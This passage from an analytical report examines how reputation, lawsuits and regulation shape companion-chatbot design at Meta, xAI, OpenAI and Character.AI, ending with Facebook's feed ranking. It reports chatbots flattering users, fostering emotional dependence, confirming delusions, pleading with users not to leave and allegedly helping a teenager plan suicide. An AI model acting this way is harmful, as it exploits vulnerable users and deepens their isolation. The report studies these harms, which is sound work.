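Large companies can run companion characters without needing them to make a profit. Meta offers its characters free on Facebook and Instagram, where it earns money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that people want more friends than they have and that AI could help meet that demand.

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages were wrong and inconsistent with the company's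 policies.

Meta's staff wrote these rules after considering how a chatbot should talk to children, and the company could not defend them in public. This failure was therefore different from an unnoticed fault in a model. Reuters also reported that Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account.

Internal Meta messages made public in January 2026, in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, show that staff wanted stricter limits on the company's chatbots. In early 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. Notes from a meeting that February recorded Zuckerberg's view that the rules should be less restrictive than staff proposed and that the company should emphasise choice and non-censorship. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental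 controls to turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the AI group had refused, saying this was Zuckerberg's decision.

Meta replied that New Mexico had picked out documents to give a misleading picture. It pointed to other messages in which Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit characters away from younger users and stop adults from creating under-age romantic ones. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

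The messages show that managers rejected a safeguard that staff supported, but not that they did so for engagement. The definition of an override requires both. Zuckerberg's recorded reason was users' freedom to choose. The complaint about boring chatbots points more towards engagement, but it comes from anonymous sources. A message linking the refusal of parental controls to expected usage would make this a clear case.

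### xAI's Ani

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced Ani in July 2025 as a companion in its Grok app. Ani is an animated young woman in a short black dress who flirts with users. A score tracks how much affection the user has earned, and a higher score unlocks more intimate behaviour. Instructions for the character that became public told the model to act as a girlfriend who is deeply in love and extremely jealous. This is much better evidence of intent than the farewell study could provide, because here the developer had written the possessiveness down.

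The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had pushed staff to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Former employees told the newspaper that, while pursuing this target, xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material despite internal warnings about legal and ethical risks. Their account comes closer to showing that a company overrode safety concerns to increase usage than the published evidence about Meta does. But the reporting relies largely on former staff, and no published document shows that xAI dropped a particular limit to meet the target.

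Musk defended companions in August 2025 by predicting that AI would overwhelm people's emotional instincts but still increase the birth rate. He added that xAI would program it to do so.

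## Reputation: what public criticism corrects and what it misses

The reputational motive is a company's wish to avoid losing customers, staff, partners or investors through public criticism. It protects users only if four things happen in turn: someone notices the harmful behaviour, someone publicises it, people blame the company, and the company loses something as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of the first three steps, and that blame always leads to a loss. The company then suffers a loss for 73 per cent of faults. If the chances are 20, 10 and 50 per cent, the figure falls to 1 per cent.

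OpenAI withdrew HH within days because users saw the fault at once, a screenshot was enough to prove it, and everyone knew the model was OpenAI's.

### Why private harm seldom becomes a scandal

Most flattery and attachment develop in private, and the user, who is best placed to notice them, often enjoys them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails could have been mistaken for simple praise, but Altman asked colleagues to look into them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

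Outsiders see even less, because they depend on what users choose to share. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations people posted online, which found dozens containing delusional or otherworldly claims. Someone ashamed of such a conversation is unlikely to post it.

Blame is also hard to assign when harm builds up slowly. A man who has stopped seeing his friends after a winter of nightly conversations with a chatbot may blame the winter. And since most chatbots flatter users to some extent, critics often blame AI in general, which does little harm to any one company's reputation.

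Complaints work better against habits that irritate people. In March 2026 OpenAI changed GPT‑5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI doesn't say in the notes what prompted the change, but anyone who reads a few answers can spot these teasers. They resemble the hints that kept people talking longest in the study of companion apps' goodbyes.

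### Whether distrust changes which chatbot people use

The clearest case of consumers punishing a chatbot company was over a military contract, not harm to users. On Friday 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. The next day, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent from the previous day's rate (Lee, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, 2026). Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's American store (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and promised to amend the contract (eWeek, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*).

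The lasting effect is much harder to establish. A fourfold rise could still involve a tiny share of users, and people who delete an app can reinstall it or keep using the website. ChatGPT was already losing market share. Three weeks before the Pentagon deal, Fortune (2026) reported that in about a year Gemini's share of the app market had risen from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent and Grok's from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent. xAI introduced its flirtatious companion Ani during that period, so controversy evidently did not stop Grok from growing. Blacker's *Gen AI Chatbots April 2026 Apptopia Data Brief* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of daily users in the United States fell below 40 per cent in March, but this continued a decline with several possible causes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that consumer use spread across age groups and countries in the same quarter.

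Surveys also find only a loose connection between trust and use. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Trust in AI generally was almost the same among users of each major chatbot, at 35 to 37 per cent. Of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 per cent trusted Claude more, yet ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 58 per cent of all respondents and Claude for 7 per cent. Of Claude's users, 76 per cent ranked it among their three most trusted chatbots, compared with 41 per cent of people who had only heard of it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

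Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Price was the main reason for 38 per cent of choices, but people would pay an extra $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations and $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers. In practice, only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80 per cent worried about how companies used their data. Distrust may matter more to whether people confide in a chatbot at all, since it was the most common reason for not using one for companionship.

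By comparison, a modest price rise seems to matter a good deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25 per cent price rise, or $5 on a $20 plan. About 20 per cent said they would switch to a competitor, and 14.5 per cent said they would give up AI tools altogether. The sample was small and the question hypothetical. Neither survey tested whether people would leave a chatbot because it flattered them or made them dependent, so the link that the reputational motive most depends on remains unproven.

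### The protest against GPT‑5

Public criticism can also penalize a company for adding a safeguard. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5, a much less sycophantic model, and removed GPT‑4o from most accounts without warning. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT-5* that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction, and it offered four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd).

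Within hours of GPT‑5's release, users complained that it was cold. Some compared it to an "overworked secretary", Fortune (2025) reported. One told Altman in a Reddit question session that it was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman replied that OpenAI would bring GPT‑4o back for Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, and would "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. GPT‑4o was available to them again within days.

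The most vocal campaigners were a small group. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected all 1,482 English posts on X that used #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. They came from 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Many others protested elsewhere, but people who were content with GPT‑5, or better off without GPT‑4o, had little reason to campaign.

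Few of the campaigners talked about moving to a rival. Lai explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in the hope of change). These users believed their companion existed only in GPT‑4o, so they couldn't take it to another company. Their protest therefore put public pressure on OpenAI but didn't show that the company would lose many subscribers.

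OpenAI made GPT‑5 warmer later in August, then updated it on 3 October to recognise distress better. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported that on 14 October Altman announced the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax most restrictions. Users would soon be able to choose a personality more like GPT‑4o's, and verified adults could have erotica from December. In the post, which Defector's *Soon ChatGPT Will Be Able To Botch Math Problems And Encourage Self-Harm* reproduces, Altman wrote that ChatGPT would act like a friend only for those who wanted it, and "not because we are usage-maxxing". The head of ChatGPT had given staff a growth target that month, which is a reason to doubt his disclaimer but doesn't disprove it.

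### GPT‑4o's retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The announcement did not mention harm. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, adds a reason from internal meetings: officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer alternatives.

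OpenAI did not back down this time, although more than 20,000 people signed petitions against retiring GPT‑4o. Some took the timing, the day before Valentine's Day, as a cruel joke. Others tried to build their own copies, since developers could still use GPT‑4o through OpenAI's programming interface (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

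By then OpenAI had little revenue to lose from the remaining users. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts their number at about 100,000, or 0.1 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily ChatGPT users. The same share of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in October would be 800,000. If all the remaining users paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose between $24 million and $192 million a year, or roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of its 2025 revenue. The real loss was probably much smaller, because many would have stayed.

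But OpenAI had itself made the number of GPT‑4o users small. After August, people had to pay to use the model and pick it from a submenu for each new conversation. The company took its larger commercial risk in August, when it replaced the default model for hundreds of millions of people, even though insiders credited GPT‑4o with big jumps in daily users. It's unclear how much OpenAI meant to sacrifice, since it expected people to prefer GPT‑5 and presented the change as a simplification.

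The following months look more like an override of safety concerns. In a public question session in late October, Altman said that GPT‑4o was harming some users, yet promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. OpenAI then sold access to it for another three and a half months, although it had a less sycophantic model ready. It said it kept GPT‑4o mainly because users liked it, but it also had grounds to fear that another sudden withdrawal would hurt people. On this evidence, safety was a real reason for retiring the model, but OpenAI acted on it only once that had become cheap. Internal forecasts of how many subscribers would cancel, if they exist, could change that judgement.

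### What the protesters stood to lose

The people who objected to a colder model had real interests at stake. About 13 per cent of the posts in Lai's sample described relying on GPT‑4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One user had built a creative business around it. A marketer in Arizona told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain. His account can't show what another model would have done, but dismissing his distress as a symptom of flattery would be callous.

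Many protesters objected as much to how OpenAI made the change as to the new model. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent also demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language. OpenAI seems to have learned from this. It removed GPT‑4o without notice in August but gave 15 days' warning in January. In May 2026 it announced 30 days' notice for GPT‑4.5 and 90 days' notice for another older model, o3. Longer notice costs little and gives people time to adjust.

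A choice of personality may also respect these users' interests. In the experiments behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants first said whether they would rather talk to a person or a chatbot about an emotional experience. The researchers then assigned some participants to their choice and others to the opposite for a five-minute conversation. The chatbot did better only among those who had chosen it. By the same reasoning, a gentle chatbot may benefit someone who wants a gentle listener, even if it would irritate someone checking a spreadsheet.

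A warm chatbot personality need not be a flattering one. OpenAI reported that all four of GPT‑5's original personalities met its internal standard for sycophancy. In October 2025, it added a rule to its Model Spec against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees ChatGPT as a companion. However, the people who choose the warmest setting may include those most likely to become dependent on it. To find out, OpenAI would have to track users of each setting for several months.

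### How the plan for erotica ended

OpenAI postponed the adult version of ChatGPT from December to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March. The company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September the project still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

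The plan had run into several problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The age-estimation system mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults, which could have let in 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-age users each week. OpenAI's well-being council had unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

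Staff questioned whether the product fitted the company's mission, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Fear of criticism is most useful when it stops a product before it can hurt anyone, as it did here. But the investors' objection depended on the upside being small, and they might have accepted the same risks in a product that promised to double subscriptions.

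### Which audiences carry weight

The groups that can damage a company's reputation see very different things.

| Audience | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal users | Changes in tone, refusals, usage limits and withdrawn models | Gradual harm to themselves or to others |
| Parents | Age settings, company promises and outside tests | Most of what their children discuss with the chatbot |
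| Business customers | How well the model does their work | Personal conversations on consumer plans |
| Staff | Internal tests, usage data and plans | Harms that nobody has measured |
| Investors | Revenue, legal risks and press coverage | Harms that have not yet led to a lawsuit or headline |

Vocal users react fastest, but mostly when they lose something. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked opinion on Reddit around model releases and found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release after which opinion clearly worsened. A new weekly usage limit was one of the main complaints. A cap on late-night conversations to protect users' well-being would probably annoy people in much the same way, although Anthropic did not introduce the weekly limit for that reason.

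Business customers could in principle put a lot of pressure on OpenAI because they supply a large share of its revenue. But they have little reason to do so over how a consumer product behaves, unless a scandal makes it embarrassing to use OpenAI as a supplier. Staff and investors had more influence over the erotica plan because they could object before its release.

Parents want stricter limits than many users do, which gives a company a commercial reason to provide them. In August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which is meant to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI also faced pressure from lawsuits and regulators, so the change can't be attributed to parents' opinion alone. Parents also have trouble checking whether such limits work. Common Sense Media tested the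 teen version that autumn and found that the promised protections often failed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*), which parents could not have learned from OpenAI's announcement.

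## Liability: lawsuits, regulators and product changes

A family can sue a chatbot company even if the public takes no interest in what happened to them. If the case goes ahead, their lawyers can demand internal messages and test results that customers and journalists rarely see. The liability motive, a company's wish to avoid damages, fines and court orders, can therefore influence a company even when fear of bad publicity does not. By early December 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits and at least ten from American states. None of the main cases had produced a verdict on whether a chatbot's design caused the harm.

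### What each kind of claim must prove

The rules differ between states, but the suits rely mostly on four kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the person or state suing must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product, its design is unreasonably dangerous, and the design was a substantial cause of the harm | Separating the design from the words the chatbot produced |
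| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm it could have foreseen | Showing what the company knew or should have known |
| Deceptive safety claims | The company made statements likely to mislead consumers about something important | Many statements about safety are too vague to be false |
| Breach of a specific statute | The company failed to do something the statute requires | Few statutes deal with engagement |

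In a design-defect case, a California jury may weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. GPT‑5's much lower sycophancy score helps plaintiffs suing over GPT‑4o, because it shows that OpenAI could build a less flattering model. OpenAI could answer that it did not yet know how to build one when it released GPT‑4o, or that many people benefited from the warmer model.

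Negligence depends more on what the company knew. Internal warnings that would prove the company overrode safety concerns would also help prove negligence, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to discourage staff from looking for harm. But a company can also be negligent if it never tests for an obvious danger.

Causation is the hardest part of a suicide or delusion case. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link to the defendant, although there are exceptions. Many users were also ill before they started using the chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had.

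A chatbot company can cause harm and still win every lawsuit. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 vulnerable people would have a crisis in a given year without a chatbot, and 14 do with one. The chatbot has caused four crises, but if nothing distinguishes those four people from the other ten, the chance that it caused any one crisis is 4 in 14, or 29 per cent. Civil courts generally require more than 50 per cent, so all 14 people would lose. Chat logs can improve a family's chances because they record what the chatbot said just before a crisis and how the user replied.

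A state that sues over deceptive safety claims usually avoids this problem because it has to show that the company misled consumers, not that the chatbot caused a particular death. This raises Q in the earlier formula (the chance that the company will have to answer for a harm), even when the harm is spread over many people. But the company can easily comply by promising less, without changing the product.

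### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

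Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts have consistently rejected negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that Garcia wanted an order changing how its characters talk, and that such an order would violate its users' right to hear them.

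On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by MTSU. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* is critical of the ruling and stresses the words "at this stage", which left the company free to argue again that the output was speech.

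Conway also held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Sycophancy is hard to classify under that distinction because a company chooses the reward signals that produce it, which seems like design, but users experience it as opinions and compliments.

The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury considered whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and no higher court reviewed the ruling on speech.

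### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family find out. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for someone to find, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and called their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you".

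The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on suicide in the year before Adam died. They say the earlier rules required the model to refuse conversations about suicide, while the later ones required it to continue them. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI did this to increase engagement, which would make the change an override. OpenAI could reply that abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal person can also be dangerous. Internal messages about why the rules changed would be much better evidence of OpenAI's motive than the change itself.

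OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

Other families and users have sued. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, alleges that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and knew that this would cause depression and psychosis in some users. Their knowledge is the difficult part to prove, since OpenAI maintains that the sycophancy was unintentional.

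In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of the California cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), or 12, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared evidence and legal questions before any trial. A central question is whether GPT‑4o was a defective product (Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' cases (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

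More suits followed in October, including one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. In KQED's December article *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. The article describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

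Lawsuits can also protect people who never used the product, which market pressure does not. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed to stop one of the resulting suits, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In another case, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within about a week of her suing, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not change the model.

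### Inquiries and the first state suit

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could show whether a company links minutes of conversation to revenue, but these orders don't accuse anyone of breaking the law or impose a penalty.

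That December, 42 state attorneys general urged more than a dozen companies to adopt stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers. A month later, Kentucky sued Character.AI in the first chatbot harm case brought by a state (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)).

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company designed characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". It also quotes a 2023 interview in which co-founder Noam Shazeer explained why Google had not released the chatbot he worked on there. He said that large companies consider "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain", and that a start-up therefore seemed the right place to move faster.

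Shazeer's comparison is central to the commercial argument. A start-up has less to lose than a larger company from the same lawsuit because no company can pay more than it owns, a limit included in Shavell's model. Character.AI is now bankrupt, and bids for its app and technology came to about $52 million. Kentucky also sued Shazeer and his co-founder personally, which may increase the amount it can recover.

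In October 2026 Kentucky released previously secret parts of the complaint. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several conversations from 2025. One character allegedly called a user worried about their weight "a whale" and advised starving for a week or two. In March 2025 another user complained to the company's help centre that a character had told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

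If that email is genuine, the company had a specific warning, which would help Kentucky prove that such harm was foreseeable. But these characters were cruel rather than flattering, so the conversations are better evidence of poor filtering than of a design that keeps people talking by pleasing them. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, and some of the users may have been adults.

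### What states allege about agreeable design

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, mainly under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes the engagement argument more directly than Kentucky's, stating that OpenAI makes money "through ChatGPT affirming whatever users tell it". Florida alleges that agreeable answers prolong conversations, which provide more training data, push people towards more expensive subscriptions and raise OpenAI's market value.

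Florida's main example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery. ChatGPT allegedly told him he needed a paid plan to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. Adler later examined the conversation and, according to Florida, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent.

The Brooks example supports Florida's point about subscriptions, but one sale does not show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people into upgrading. Once Brooks was paying a flat fee, each further hour of conversation cost OpenAI money. Florida makes these allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not established them at first hand. Florida relies largely on news reports and outside studies, including one by Fang and colleagues. They found that heavy users were lonelier, but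 this does not show that ChatGPT made them lonelier.

Suing Altman personally could matter more than the size of any fine. A manager can otherwise leave before the company is sued, but Altman would remain a defendant even if he left OpenAI. Florida law can hold officers liable for deceptive practices they directed or knowingly permitted, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

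Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If a court counted each of a hypothetical 20,000 misled users as one violation, the maximum would be $200 million. Courts have considerable discretion over both the number of violations and the size of the penalty.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies unfounded claims of safety as the main charge. The states also present ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate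 compassion and encourage long conversations, including with minors, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

The eight states suing OpenAI are following a method that New Mexico used to win $942 million from Meta over social media (Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). An award of that size would equal about 7 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A group of 42 states led by New York is also investigating OpenAI, and California sued in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

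OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that rules should cover the whole industry, not just one company. Platformer expects the company to argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis. The second argument is weaker against a state than against a family, because a state can win by proving that OpenAI misled parents, whatever condition their children were in.

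### Laws on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services.

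When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps against sexually explicit images and, at least every three hours, suggest a break and remind the user that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum helps people who can prove a violation and some injury but not the amount of their losses.

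The three-hour interval limits what the reminder can achieve. Character.AI's users averaged 80 minutes a day in 2025, so a typical user would never have seen the reminder. A teenager who talked for two hours and fifty minutes every night would not have seen it either.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it would amount to a ban for minors.

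Other governments have chosen different rules:

- **New York** has since November 2025 required companion chatbots to remind users of any age, every three hours, that they aren't human, and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day.
- **The European Union** bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
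- **China's** internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 that would forbid companies to make dependence a design goal and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

The European ban could in principle cover a companion chatbot that pleads with users not to leave. But a regulator would have to show that the pleading was likely to cause significant harm, and the published experiments on it measured only a few extra minutes of conversation. China's proposal targets what the design is intended to do, so internal documents would be crucial to enforcing it.

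### What companies changed

Several companies added safeguards that could reduce use while they faced lawsuits or investigations.

| Date | Safeguard | Who it covers | Evidence on whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Character.AI's separate model for minors | Users registered as under 18 | Kentucky cites harmful conversations from 2025, some with children |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT's break reminders | All users in long sessions | Effect on use and well-being unproven |
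| September 2025 | ChatGPT's parental controls | Minors who link their account to a parent's | Florida alleges that parents get alerts only in "limited situations" |
| November 2025 | End of open-ended chat on Character.AI | Users registered as under 18 | Kentucky alleges that children can enter a false birth date |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Users OpenAI identifies as under 18 | Common Sense Media found that some protections failed |

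The timing suggests liability mattered, but not equally for each change. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while it faced several lawsuits. OpenAI's parental controls came a month after the Raines sued. But OpenAI announced break reminders about three weeks before that suit, so the suit can't have prompted them. Throughout this period, bad publicity and expected regulation were also pushing the companies to make such changes.

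Liability can also affect a company long before a verdict. Character.AI restricted minors' use about a year after Garcia sued and about two months before it settled the case. OpenAI faces added pressure because it plans to sell shares and, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* points out, would have to disclose Florida's suit to investors as a risk.

There is much less evidence that the safeguards protect people. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, after its tests in October 2026, urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product. It also notes that everything the eight states allege may have happened before ChatGPT for Teens existed. Courts can still penalise past conduct, but they are more likely to order changes if the problem continues, so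 independent tests of the current product could be important evidence.

Every limit for minors also depends on knowing which users are minors. While OpenAI was planning its adult version, its age-estimation system had a reported error rate that would leave millions of under-age users without the teenage protections.

Adults have far less protection, although several of the people in these lawsuits were adults, including Irwin, Brooks and Soelberg. OpenAI has trained newer models to recognise distress and discourage emotional reliance, and it shows adults break reminders, but they can dismiss them. Families and users sued over GPT‑4o in 2025, but OpenAI did not withdraw it from paying adults until February 2026. This suggests that the threat of damages alone is not enough to make a company withdraw a product that users love.

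Most adults use chatbots without harm and can decide how to spend their time, so there are good reasons to restrict them less. But some rules would protect adults without limiting how long they can chat. For example, a ban on characters that plead with users who say goodbye would still let everyone stay as long as they like. California's law doesn't include such a ban.

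## Facebook's choices between engagement and safety

It usually takes internal documents to show that a company overrode a safeguard, and few have emerged from chatbot companies. Many more have emerged from Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed a large collection to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A group of 17 news organisations obtained the redacted copies that her lawyers gave to Congress.

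The documents describe the work of Facebook's integrity teams, whose job was to make content on the site more trustworthy and less harmful. Their data scientists studied which posts spread, surveyed users about what they had seen, and tested changes to how Facebook ranked posts. Executives decided which changes to launch.

### How Facebook ranked posts

Facebook's News Feed is a scrolling list of posts from friends, groups and publishers. To decide their order, Facebook estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe this sum as the typical core of a large platform's ranking system, which often has hundreds of further adjustments. In simplified form:

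score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(emoji reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

This resembles the weighted reward used to train chatbots, except that Facebook uses it to choose among posts that people have already written.

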